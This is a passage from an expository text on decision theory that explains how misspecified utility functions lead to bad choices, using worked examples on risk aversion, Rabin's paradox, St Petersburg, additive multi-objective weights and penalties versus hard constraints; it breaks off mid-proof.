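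## Treating money or a score as if it were utility

A cost table in money treats a loss of 5,000 euros as five times as bad as a loss of 1,000. That is about right for a bank with thousands of small loans, but wrong for a household with 6,000 euros in savings, which would miss the fifth thousand far more than the first. Both prefer more money to less, so money ranks sure outcomes correctly for both, but MEU needs more than a correct ranking, as the umbrella example showed.

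Suppose someone can choose between 90 for sure and a gamble with equal chances of paying 200 or nothing. If their utility equals the money, the gamble has an expected utility of 100, against 90 for the sure sum, so they should take the gamble. If their utility is the square root of the money, the gamble has an expected utility of half of √200, or 7.07, against √90, or 9.49, for the sure sum, so they should refuse it. Both functions rank sure amounts in the same order, so asking the person which of two sure amounts they prefer wouldn't show which function is theirs.

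### Curves and certainty equivalents

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the decision maker values as much as the gamble. With the square-root utility, the even chance of 200 is worth the same as a sure 50, since both have an expected utility of about 7.07. With a linear utility, the gamble's certainty equivalent is 100. An adviser who wrongly assumed a linear utility would tell this person to choose the gamble over a sure 90, even though the person would prefer a sure 51 to the gamble.

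The square root is a concave function, which means that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Jensen's inequality states that for any concave $u$ and any uncertain amount $X$,

$$E[u(X)]\le u(E[X]).$$

This follows from comparing the curve with the straight line that touches it at the average amount. A concave curve never rises above this line, so its average height is at most the line's average height. The line's average height is its height at the average amount, which is $u(E[X])$. A person with a concave utility therefore never values a gamble above its average payout, which economists call being risk-averse. For a convex function, where each unit adds more than the last, the inequality reverses. If utility is the square of the money, the even chance of 200 is worth as much as a certain 141 or so. Only a straight line, which is a positive affine transformation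 of money, always makes the certainty equivalent equal to the average.

Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example of how badly treating utility as proportional to money can work. A startup has a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise pays nothing, so on average it doubles the stake. Someone who maximises expected money would stake everything on each of ten such offers in a row. Their average final wealth would be 1,024 times what they started with, but they would have only a one-in-ten-million chance of winning every round and would otherwise end up with nothing. With a logarithmic utility, which rises by the same amount every time wealth doubles, they would stake only a ninth of their wealth in each round.

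### Choosing a final design

The same issue arises with scores. Engineers often test a few designs, use a statistical model to predict how others would score, and then pick one for permanent use. Garnett (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization*, treats the final choice as a decision under uncertainty. For each design, the model gives a probability distribution over its true score $\phi$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the engineer should pick the design with the highest expected utility. The most common utility in the field is the score itself, which makes expected utility equal to $\mu$, so the uncertainty does not affect the choice.

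Suppose the predicted scores of two designs are normally distributed, the first with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the second with a mean of 10.5 and a standard deviation of 4. If utility is linear in the score, the second has the higher expected utility. But if the score is the strength of a bracket that will break in use below 8, the first design has a 98% chance of holding and the second only 73%. If the score is instead the speed of a racing boat that must exceed 12 to win, the first has a 2% chance of winning and the second 35%. The right attitude to risk therefore depends on what the score is for, and even a cautious engineer might be right to choose the riskier boat.

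Garnett suggests ranking designs by $\mu+\beta\sigma$, where a negative $\beta$ penalises uncertainty. With $\beta=-0.5$ the two designs get 9.5 and 8.5. He notes that when the predictions are normally distributed, some concave utility function leads to the same recommendations. Without that assumption the formula can go wrong, because it penalises spread above the mean as much as spread below it. A free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 100 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so it gets 10 − 15 = −5. Someone following the formula would throw the ticket away, even though that lowers expected utility under any utility function that rises with money.

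A simpler precaution is to choose only among designs that have already been tested or whose uncertainty is below some limit. This protects against a faulty model, which a concave utility doesn't, because it takes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from that same model. Garnett says that risk-averse utilities are rare in research on this kind of optimisation, although he considers risk neutrality "often questionable".

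### Averaging too early

A planner who values money linearly can still make a mistake by replacing an uncertain quantity in the model with its average. Suppose a factory can make 100 units, and demand will be either 50 or 150 with equal probability. At the average demand of 100, the factory would sell 100 units. But it will actually sell either 50 or 100, an average of 75, because capacity limits its sales when demand is high. Sales are the smaller of demand and capacity, which is a concave function of demand, so by Jensen's inequality, using average demand can overstate average sales but never understate them.

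The error can change which factory to build. Let each unit of capacity cost 8 and each sale bring in 10.

| | Profit at average demand | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity 50 | 500 − 400 = 100 | 500 − 400 = 100 |
| Capacity 100 | 1,000 − 800 = 200 | 750 − 800 = −50 |

A planner who uses average demand builds the larger factory and expects a profit of 200, but the factory will lose 50 on average. Using average demand underestimates convex quantities, such as the number of customers turned away. The larger factory turns away no customers when demand is average, but 25 on average across all levels of demand.

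The remedy is to calculate the outcome and its utility in every state before averaging. If the factory's owner is also risk-averse, utility is a curved function of profit, just as profit is a curved function of demand, so averaging demand or profit first introduces an error.

### From small bets to large ones

If the utility of money is curved, someone has to decide how curved. Fitting the curve to a person's answers about small bets can have absurd consequences, as Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. Many people refuse an even chance of losing 10 dollars or winning 11. If someone has a concave utility for their total wealth and would refuse this bet however rich they were, they must also refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning any amount, however large.

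The proof is short. Refusing the bet at wealth $w$ means that

$$u(w+11)-u(w)\le u(w)-u(w-10).$$

So the next 11 dollars are worth no more than the last 10. Because the curve is concave, the last 11 dollars are worth at least 1.1 times as much as the last 10. If we cut wealth into steps of 11 dollars, each step is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the step below it. Let the next step up be worth 1. All the steps above the person's present wealth, without limit, are then worth at most

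$$1+\tfrac{10}{11}+\left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2+\dots=11.$$

Losing 100 dollars means losing at least nine steps, which together are worth at least $1.1+1.1^2+\dots+1.1^9$, or about 14.9, and no prize can make up for that loss.

The refusals need not extend to every level of wealth. If someone turns down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110 whenever they have less than 300,000 dollars, then with 290,000 they must also turn down an even chance of losing 2,000 or winning 12 million. Utility functions used in practice behave the same way. The exponential utility $-e^{-x/110}$ makes a person almost exactly indifferent to an even chance of losing 10 dollars or winning 11, but it also makes them refuse any even chance of losing 77 dollars, whatever the prize. An adviser who fitted this function to small bets and then used it to plan a pension would give terrible advice.

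One reply is that people don't refuse the small bet at all levels of wealth. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, point out that refusing over a range of wealth requires a minimum degree of risk aversion, and compare this minimum with empirical estimates. They conclude that refusing small gambles is consistent with expected utility. Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, tested whether people go on refusing as their wealth rises. They gave 590 students 28 choices each between a sure sum and a slightly better gamble around it. The sure sum served as the student's wealth in the laboratory, and the possible gains and losses around it stayed much the same. As the sum rose from 15 to 135 dollars, the estimated chance of refusing the gamble fell from 68% to 33%.

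That undermines Rabin's premise for these students, but it also fits badly with a utility of total wealth. If they had added each gamble to everything they owned, an extra 120 dollars should hardly have mattered. In an earlier experiment by James Cox and others, most of 41 German students refused to risk 100 euros to win 110 at levels of wealth from 3,000 to 110,000 euros. Harrison and colleagues object that this wealth was so unlikely to be paid out that the students may have regarded it as hypothetical.

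Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, accept the proof but argue that it applies only to the utility of final wealth. The axioms of expected utility also allow outcomes to be gains and losses. One of their utility functions is curved for changes of up to 100 dollars in either direction and straight beyond that. An agent with this function refuses to risk 100 dollars to win 110, but accepts a risk of 1,000 to win 1,700. However, when outcomes are defined this way, two descriptions of the same final wealth can have different utilities.

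In *Resolving Rabin's Paradox*, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2017) found that people's choices do depend on how the options are described. They first offered 77 students in Rotterdam a bet that would lose 10 euros or win 11, and 88% refused it. They then offered two more choices that led to almost the same final amounts: about 11 euros for sure, or roughly even chances of 1 and 22. In one version, the students received 11 euros and could then risk losing 10 to win 11 more. In the other, they received 1 euro and chose between 10 more for sure and a gamble on 0 or 21. In the first version 78% chose the safe option, compared with 62% in the second. The difference is about a dozen students, so its size is uncertain, but a utility of final wealth can't account for any of it. The paper attributes Rabin's paradox to loss aversion, which makes a loss weigh about twice as much as an equal gain.

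Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, showed that similar arguments apply to many rivals of MEU, so replacing it with another theory doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, take into account that people's wealth is already uncertain. Accepting the bet of 10 against 11 shifts the distribution of their wealth up by 11 half the time and down by 10 half the time. If the distribution is spread widely enough, with a thick lower tail, then for every level of wealth, accepting raises the chance of ending up above it. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then accept, whatever their attitude to risk. A standard deviation of 200 dollars is enough for one common type of distribution, and an investor with 100,000 dollars in an index fund faces a standard deviation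 of about 1,000 dollars in a single day. Yet in a survey of a bank's clients with a median wealth above 10 million dollars, 71% refused a hypothetical even chance of losing 500 dollars or winning 550. Mu and colleagues infer that people who refuse such bets are judging each one in isolation.

None of these replies justifies extending a curve fitted only to small bets. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026) avoids this with a model in which the penalty on losses shrinks as the stakes grow, so a person can refuse a small favourable bet but accept the same bet scaled up. For someone who wants to apply MEU to their total wealth, the simplest policy is to treat utility as linear in money when the stakes are small. Mu and colleagues cite Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt's result that anyone with a smooth utility function will accept a favourable bet if the stakes are small enough.

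### Prizes without limit

A utility function that keeps rising can give enormous weight to very unlikely events. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player receives 2 dollars if this happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds 1 dollar to the average payout ($\tfrac12\times2$, $\tfrac14\times4$ and so on), so the average is infinite. Someone who maximised expected money would give up everything they own to play once.

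If the casino has only about a billion dollars, and so stops doubling the prize after 30 tosses, the game's expected payout is 31 dollars. More than a third of that comes from games that last over 20 tosses, which happen about once in a million games. An analyst who leaves out one extremely unlikely jackpot, or gets its size wrong, can therefore change the estimate substantially.

Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithmic utility, which makes the game worth only 4 dollars to someone who starts with nothing. But if the prizes grow so fast that their logarithms double from each prize to the next, the expected utility is infinite again. A utility function avoids this problem in every such game only if it is bounded, meaning that its value stays within fixed limits however good or bad the outcome.

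Bounding utility also has a drawback. Suppose the utility of $x$ dollars is $x/(x+1{,}000{,}000)$, which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. A million dollars then has utility 1/2, so the person would rather have a sure million than a 49% chance of any larger sum. Harrison and colleagues give a more extreme case. If someone is indifferent between gaining a sure dollar and an even chance of gaining 3 dollars or nothing, however much they already have, one utility function that fits is $1-0.618^x$. Someone with this function prefers a sure dollar to a one-in-four chance of a million. For dollars, one can avoid the problem by choosing a function that levels off only at sums far above any at stake. This is harder for lives saved, where a limit implies that beyond some number, saving another million people hardly matters.

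Another proposal keeps the utilities unchanged and ignores very small probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of rivals to expected utility traces this idea back to the Bernoullis. If we ignore every outcome with a chance below one in a million, the St Petersburg game is worth 19 dollars. But the answer depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Almost any ordinary event can be divided into possibilities that each have a chance below one in a million, and ignoring all of them would leave no outcomes to compare.

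Infinite expected values can make MEU rank games wrongly even when they are free to play. The Petrograd game pays one dollar more than the St Petersburg game however the coin lands, so it is better, but MEU ranks them equal because both have infinite expected value. Mark Colyvan proposed averaging the differences in utility between two acts in each state instead of comparing their separate averages. Here the difference is always 1, so his method ranks the Petrograd game higher. The method agrees with MEU whenever the number of states is finite. But it keeps the same utilities and probabilities, so very unlikely jackpots can still dominate a choice.

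### Outcomes described too coarsely

The preferences that Allais described, which no utilities for the prizes alone can fit, may arise because the outcomes are described too coarsely. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a version with an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue, and prizes in pounds:

| | Red (80) | Green (19) | Blue (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
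| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| D | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0 |

Many people prefer B to A and C to D. The usual way to redescribe the outcome of getting nothing from D is to include the frustration of having turned down a sure thousand.

For someone who values money linearly, B is worth 228 pounds and A is worth 200. Without the frustration, D is worth 1,028 pounds and C is worth 1,000. The frustration has only a 1 in 100 chance of occurring, so it must be worse than losing 2,800 pounds to make C better than D. It could be much milder for someone with a more concave utility. We can test the redescription by asking what the person would pay to avoid the feeling. If the answer is 50 pounds, the explanation fails for anyone whose utility is close to linear.

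The check isn't always possible. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone making these choices near death, with the money going to children who will never hear about the draw. Nobody will be left to feel frustrated, but the person may still prefer B and C because they dislike needless risk. The outcome would then have to include having taken an avoidable risk, which brings back the worry that redescription can excuse any behaviour. A sensible rule for writing down a utility function is to add a feature only if its value can be estimated from other choices.

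Lara Buchak keeps the outcomes as they are and changes the rule for averaging them. Her theory starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each step up in utility to the next better outcome, multiplied by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the chance of doing at least that well. MEU is the special case $r(p)=p$. If $r(p)=p^2$ and utility equals money, B is worth 43 and A 40, while C is worth 1,000 and D 987, so both usual preferences follow. Critics object that people who choose by such a rule may abandon their own plans partway through or turn down free information.

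### One person, several curves

Buchak's theory also raises a problem for measuring utility curves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who would each rather have one cup of coffee than an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting one. MEU can represent both only with a concave utility, which misrepresents how much the second person would enjoy another cup.

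Asking about more bets may not reveal the difference. Someone with a square-root utility who follows MEU values a chance $p$ of a single prize $X$ at $(p\sqrt{X})^2 = p^2X$. Someone who values money linearly but squares the probabilities gets the same figure. Both would sell an even chance of 200 for 50 and a 75% chance of 200 for 112.50. For either person, an analyst who assumes MEU and sets the utility of 200 at 1 would record utilities of 0.5 for 50 and 0.75 for 112.50.

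Analysts often build a utility curve by chaining, which means using the answer to one question as a prize in the next. After concluding that 50 has utility 0.5, the analyst asks what an even chance of 50 or 200 is worth. The answer should have utility 0.75. The person with the square-root utility again says 112.50, but the person who squares probabilities says 50 + 150/4 = 87.50. The analyst now has two amounts with utility 0.75 for the second person, and so two different curves, although that person's true curve is a straight line.

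*Lottery Equivalents* lists both faults among the drawbacks of standard methods: the curve depends on the probabilities in the questions, and chaining passes any bias in one answer on to the next, sometimes magnifying it. Before offering the Rotterdam students the corrected bets, Bleichrodt and colleagues measured how the students weighted probabilities. On average, the students gave a 63% chance of a gain the weight that MEU would give a 50% chance. A typical student with a linear utility would therefore value a 63% chance of 200 euros at about 100 euros, and an analyst who assumed MEU would record the utility of 100 euros as 0.63 when it should be 0.5. After allowing for this weighting, they found that the students' utility for these modest sums was linear.

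Probability weighting can't explain every inconsistency. One common way to measure utility is to ask people what sure amount is as good as a given gamble. Another is to fix the sure amount and ask what probability of winning would make the gamble equally good. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, put both kinds of question to the same people in four experiments, with separate tests for gains and losses. Each person answered one kind of question first and later a linked question of the other kind, and the two methods gave systematically different results. Suppose a woman says an even chance of 200 is worth 70 to her. If she is later asked what chance of 200 is as good as 70 for sure, she should say 50%, even if she weights probabilities oddly, because the second question only reverses the first. If she says 60% instead,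 the utility of 70 is 0.5 by one method and 0.6 by the other, and an adviser has no obvious reason to prefer either.

Sure amounts seem to cause part of the trouble. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility describes people well when all the options are uncertain, but fails near certainty for about 40% of them. *Lottery Equivalents* therefore recommends comparing gambles with other gambles, which removes the special attraction of a sure thing but not every distortion. The person who squares probabilities would still look exactly like someone with a square-root utility, because squaring affects both gambles in the comparison.

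Asking more questions doesn't help if the analyst interprets the answers using the wrong theory. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) considers a method that starts with many candidate utility functions and uses each answer to discard those that contradict it. In its example, the person's choices follow prospect theory, which includes loss aversion and probability weighting, but the analyst assumes expected utility. A single truthful answer then leads the analyst to discard the person's real utility function. Later answers can't restore it because they only remove candidates.

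## Adding several objectives into one number

A car buyer cares about safety, fuel economy and looks as well as money, so even a perfectly measured utility curve for money can't choose a car. The usual way to combine several objectives is the additive model

$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,v_i(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an option's level on objective $i$, the value function $v_i$ converts that level into a number from 0 (the worst level on the scale) to 1 (the best), and $w_i$ is the objective's weight. INCOSE, the professional society for systems engineers, calls this the most common model for decisions with several objectives. It can get very large. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) recalls a study from 1998 in which Parnell and others scored 43 concepts for US Air Force systems on 134 attributes each.

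### When adding is legitimate

Adding objectives together assumes that an improvement on one is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Someone looking for a flat might pay an extra 100 euros a month for a parking space if the flat is far from a station, but nothing extra if it is next to one. A sum with a fixed weight for parking gives the space the same value in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.

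In 1959, Gérard Debreu worked out when a sum over objectives can correctly rank outcomes that involve no uncertainty. With three or more objectives, and under some technical conditions, the objectives must be mutually preferentially independent, which means that how someone trades off any of them against each other never depends on the levels of the rest. According to *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014), this rarely holds in practice.

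Adding separate values for each objective requires a stricter condition when the options are gambles. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives the example of a person whose utility is 5 when healthy and wealthy, 2 when only healthy, 1 when only wealthy and 0 when neither. One gamble makes all four outcomes equally likely, and its expected utility is 2. Another gives an even chance of both or neither, and its expected utility is 2.5. Health and wealth each have a probability of 1/2 in both gambles, so a sum of separate values for them would score the gambles equally. But this person prefers the second gamble because good health makes money more useful.

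If an analyst measures the two improvements separately, as 2 for health and 1 for wealth, and adds them, having both scores 3 instead of 5. Offered a choice between health without wealth for certain and an even chance of both or neither, the analyst would score the sure option at 2 and the gamble at 1.5, and so recommend the sure option when the person would rather gamble. Multiplying fits these preferences exactly if health scores 3 and its absence 1, wealth scores 2 and its absence 1, and 1 is subtracted from the product. Bacchus and Grove also describe an intermediate approach, in which some objectives can be added once certain others are held fixed, so an analyst needs a joint table only for the ones that interact.

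### A weight belongs to a range

Even when adding objectives is legitimate, a statement like "safety matters twice as much as price" doesn't determine a choice. Suppose a car buyer gives safety a weight of 2 and price a weight of 1. Safety runs from 0 to 10 on a crash-test scale. The price scale gives 1 to the cheapest car on the buyer's list, at 20,000 euros, and 0 to the most expensive.

| | Price | Safety | Score if the dearest car costs 25,000 | Score if the dearest car costs 40,000 |
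|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 20,000 | 6 | 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 | 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 |
| Car B | 24,000 | 8 | 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8 | 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 |

Adding a 40,000-euro car that the buyer would never consider switches the choice from A to B, because it widens the range over which price is scored. On the first scale, the price weight of 1 is spread over 5,000 euros, so one safety point is worth 1,000 euros. On the second, the same weight is spread over 20,000 euros, so a safety point is worth 4,000. Each extra safety point in car B costs 2,000 euros, so B wins only on the second scale. To keep the original exchange rate, the buyer must multiply the weight on price by four when the range quadruples, and then A wins again.

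The mistake is easiest to make when the options hardly differ on the objective people consider most important. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, imagines a buyer choosing between an Accord at 16,100 dollars, a Saturn at 16,000 and a Cavalier at 15,900. The Accord is best on fuel economy, performance and style, and the Cavalier is worst or joint worst on all three. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. If every scale runs from 0 for the worst of the three cars to 10 for the best, the Cavalier scores 7.0, the Saturn 4.1 and the Accord 3.0 (Monat prints 0.3, a slip). So the buyer chooses the worst car to save 200 dollars. The buyer presumably set the 0.7 with car prices in general in mind, for which Monat assumes a range of 8,000 dollars. Adjusting all four weights to the ranges among these three cars reduces price's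 share of the total weight to 0.18, and the Accord wins easily.

### How people set weights

Swing weighting is a way of asking for weights that takes each objective's range into account. The analyst describes an imaginary option that is at its worst on every objective and asks which one the person would most like to raise from worst to best. That change, or swing, gets 100 points. The person then rates the other swings against it, and the analyst scales the points to sum to one. A car buyer who would pay 1,000 euros for each safety point values the full safety swing, from 0 to 10, at 10,000 euros. If prices range over 5,000 euros, safety gets 100 points and price gets 50. If they range over 20,000 euros, price gets 100 and safety gets 50. The weights change with the price range even though the buyer would still pay the same amount for a safety point.

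Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) tested whether people's weights change with the range. Two experiments compared swing weights with direct ratings of importance and with trade-off weights, which an analyst works out from pairs of options the person finds equally good. Monat reports the results on an index that is 0 if the weights don't change with the range and 1 if they change as much as they should. Direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-offs between 0.63 and 0.78.

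For cars A and B, the difference between those figures changes which car the buyer chooses. When the price range grows from 5,000 to 20,000 euros, the ratio of the price weight to the safety weight should rise from 0.5 to 2, and A wins whenever the ratio is above 1. A buyer who makes only 12% of the required change reaches a ratio of 0.68 and wrongly picks B, while one who makes 62% of it reaches 1.43 and picks A. An adjustment of that size isn't always enough. In Monat's example, a buyer with an index of 0.62 still chooses the Cavalier, by 5.07 to 4.94.

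In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber, who devised the index, also found in experiments that people adjust too little. Monat gives the average score as 0.34.

Monat concludes that people think of importance as fixed, so analysts should change the scales instead. Each scale would run from a level the buyer considers terrible to one they consider excellent, regardless of the options available. In a test with 42 students and staff, everyone ranked the Accord first and the Saturn above the Cavalier by this method. With swing weights, six put the Cavalier above the Saturn. Monat counts those six as mistaken, although someone might prefer 100 dollars to one mile per gallon and a point of style. The weights themselves are better evidence of under-adjustment. People for whom the two methods disagreed gave a 200-dollar difference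 in price a median swing weight of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the rest.

The proposal works only if the range that people name is the one they had in mind when they rated importance. The prices that Monat's participants called terrible ran from 22,000 to 60,000 dollars. If two buyers both give price a weight of 0.35, but one has a range of 10,000 dollars and the other 40,000, their exchange rates differ by a factor of four. It seems unlikely that their tastes always differ that much. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others, though Monat replies that those ranges were still tied to the options on offer.

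Trade-off questions and swing weights have faults too. Fischer found that trade-offs put more weight on the most important attribute than the other two methods did. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people about apartments and found that trade-off weights depend on which attribute the analyst uses as the reference. Using both the most and the least important attributes as references reduced the bias. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, 459 people gave swing weights to seven features of glucose monitors. The average weights all fell between 0.12 and 0.17, and an equal split would give each feature 0.14. People may have spread their points evenly to save effort, but individual weights varied widely, so strong and opposite preferences could also have cancelled out in the averages.

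Whichever method an analyst uses, converting the weights back into ordinary units takes a minute. A buyer who is told "your weights mean you would pay 4,000 euros for one safety point" can say whether that is true.

### Paying twice for one benefit

Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, describes 12 mistakes people make when deciding how much gain on one objective should compensate for a loss on another. Two of them are setting trade-offs without regard to the range and trading off means as if they were ends. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, call an objective fundamental if someone wants it for its own sake in the decision at hand, and a means objective if it is useful only for achieving something else.

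Suppose a town wants fewer road injuries and scores each injury prevented at 10 points. Speed humps would prevent four a year by slowing traffic by 10 kilometres an hour. Better street lighting would prevent five and leave speeds unchanged. Lighting scores 50 points and the humps score 40. But if a planner adds "slower traffic" as a separate objective, at 2 points per kilometre an hour, the humps score 60. This total counts the benefit of slower traffic twice, so the town would choose the humps and have one more injury a year than with lighting.

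The same objective can be a means for one person and an end for another. Bond and colleagues mention students who want knowledge only to earn a higher salary and others who enjoy having it. If the town's residents also want quieter streets, slower traffic has a second benefit. The planner should then score quiet as a separate objective and leave speed out of the scoring.

Caution can also distort a trade-off. An official who thinks preventing a death is worth 5 million euros may write 10 million to be on the safe side. The ministry will then spend 8 million to prevent one death instead of spending it on something else, such as a hospital ward. Exaggerating one weight in a weighted sum is not a safe choice, because it makes every other objective count for less by comparison.

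### Compromises that no weights can choose

Sometimes the weights aren't the problem. Suppose three flats have these scores for quiet and for closeness to work:

| | Quiet | Closeness | Weighted sum, with weight $w$ on quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 10 | 0 | $10w$ |
| City flat | 0 | 10 | $10(1-w)$ |
| Suburban flat | 4 | 4 | 4 |

None of the three is worse than another on both counts, and many people would choose the suburban flat, but a weighted sum never will. If $w$ is at least 1/2, the cottage scores 5 or more, and if $w$ is at most 1/2, the city flat does. On a graph with quiet on one axis and closeness on the other, the suburban flat lies below the straight line between the other two. This puts a dent in the efficient frontier, which is the set of options that no other option beats on every objective, and a weighted sum can't choose an option in a dent. If the suburban flat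 had scored 6 and 6, it would have been above the line, and a weighted sum would have chosen it for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

Adjusting the weights therefore can't give the right answer in such a case, but the additive model may still be usable. The table treats the raw scores as values, so going from 0 to 4 on quiet is worth less than going from 4 to 10. If each value is instead the square root of the score, the suburban flat gets 2 for any weights and the others get at most 3.16 times the larger weight. The suburban flat then wins whenever $w$ is between about 0.37 and 0.63. The mistake was to use linear value functions for someone who badly wants to avoid a zero on either objective.

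### Penalties in place of limits

Some requirements are not meant to be traded against other objectives. A haulage company, for example, must keep its drivers within their legal hours. Suppose its scheduling program scores each plan by profit in euros and subtracts 1,000 for a breach. If an illegal plan earns 1,200 euros more than the best legal one, the program chooses it. With a penalty of 10,000, the program would still choose an illegal plan that earned more than 10,000 euros extra. When a breach is uncertain, even a small gain can be enough. Under the 1,000 penalty, a plan with a 5% chance of a breach loses only 50 points in expected utility, so the program would choose it for 60 euros of extra profit.

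An infinite penalty would be no better. Almost every plan carries some chance that traffic will make a driver late, so almost all of them would score minus infinity and MEU couldn't rank them. An infinite penalty would also violate the continuity axiom. A more practical rule is to consider only plans with, say, less than a 1% chance of a breach, and maximise expected utility among those.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties in training neural networks, where designers often handle a requirement by multiplying it by a fixed coefficient and adding it to the quantity they are minimising. Their simplest example is to minimise $\cos x$, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.6, the smallest achievable $\cos x$ is 0.8. Suppose the designer replaces the limit with a penalty and minimises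 $\cos x+c\sin x$. For any $c$ below 1 the answer is $x=\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1 and breaks the limit. For any $c$ above 1 it is $x=0$, which is well within the limit but leaves $\cos x$ at 1. No coefficient gives the right answer, because the whole trade-off curve bulges away from the origin, so the weighted sum is always smallest at one of the curve's ends.

Where the curve has no dents, a correct coefficient exists, but nobody knows it in advance. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, at least half of a network's parameters had to be zero, and finding a suitable coefficient took seven complete training runs. They also object that penalties make it easy to weaken a requirement unnoticed. Lowering a coefficient looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a limit on a language model's unsafe answers is an obvious change of policy.

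They recommend stating the limit and letting the program adjust the coefficient during training, raising it while the network breaks the limit and lowering it when the network is well within it. This method solved the $\cos x$ problem at every limit they tried, given enough damping to stop the coefficient from overshooting. They concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, that a network may meet a limit on its training data but break it on new data, and that penalties often suit softer preferences. A household that treats a 300,000-euro budget as a strict limit will reject a far better house at 300,500, which is as much a misspecification as the haulier's penalty.

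### Averaging before or after combining

When a decision involves several objectives and uncertain outcomes, an analyst has to combine the objectives and average over the outcomes, and the order can matter. MEU combines the objectives first, by finding the utility of each complete outcome, and then averages those utilities. Many programs average each objective separately and then apply the utility function to the averages. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) compare the two procedures in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, using two lotteries and a utility function that adds the squares of two scores. The first lottery gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1.

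| | Average scores | Utility of the averages | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | (3, 3) | 18 | 19 |
| Second lottery | (1.9, 2.9) | 12.02 | 19.4 |

Averaging the scores before applying the utility function ranks the first lottery far above the second, while MEU ranks the second slightly higher. The two procedures always agree if utility is a weighted sum of the raw scores, but by Jensen's inequality they can differ if utility is curved. Averaging first can go badly wrong, as the three flats show. Tossing a coin between the cottage and the city flat gives average scores of 5 and 5, which beat the suburban flat's 4 and 4 under any utility that rises with both scores. But whoever tosses the coin ends up in a home that scores zero on one count.

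Sometimes the average result is what matters. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a patient who will have a treatment once, and should care about the utility of each possible result, with a company that processes large numbers of videos a day and cares about average power use and speed. MEU can handle the company's case too, if the outcome is the whole day's work rather than a single video. The day's averages are then nearly certain, so it makes little difference whether the company applies its utility function before or after taking the expectation.

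The problem is harder when harm builds up over different periods. Mertens and colleagues imagine three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances, with skilled workers absorbing less. Each worker's score falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the dose rises, passing one half at 25 units for a single day or 400 for a month. The program adds up the three scores. Ignoring random variation, if the most skilled worker always does the most toxic task and the least skilled does the mildest, the daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8. These are all below 25, but the first worker's monthly dose is 525. If the least skilled worker does the most toxic task and the most skilled does the middle one, the daily doses are 56, 6.25 and 4.

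The first arrangement scores much higher on the daily curve, by 2.98 to 2.00. The second scores higher on the monthly curve, by 1.98 to 1.92, although it nearly doubles the total dose. On the monthly curve, more exposure barely lowers the score of a worker already far above 400 units, so the sum improves when one person takes nearly all the harm, which few employers would endorse. Mertens and colleagues argue that a responsible employer must consider every timescale at once, and that existing methods handle only one. MEU allows employers to consider them all, since an outcome can be the full record of everyone's daily doses. But someone still has to write a utility function for that record, including how much worse it is for one worker to bear the harm than for three to share it.

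## Leaving out something that matters

A utility function can correctly weigh every objective it includes and still leave out one that matters. This omission can do far more damage than getting every number slightly wrong, because the damage from small errors is bounded.

### The cost of a small error

Suppose the specified utility $v$ differs from the intended utility $u$ by at most $e$ on every outcome. Averaging can't make the difference any larger, so each act's expected utility is also off by at most $e$. Let $\hat a$ be the act with the highest expected specified utility and $a^*$ the act with the highest expected intended utility. Then

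$$\begin{aligned}
EU_u(\hat a)&\ge EU_v(\hat a)-e\\
&\ge EU_v(a^*)-e\\
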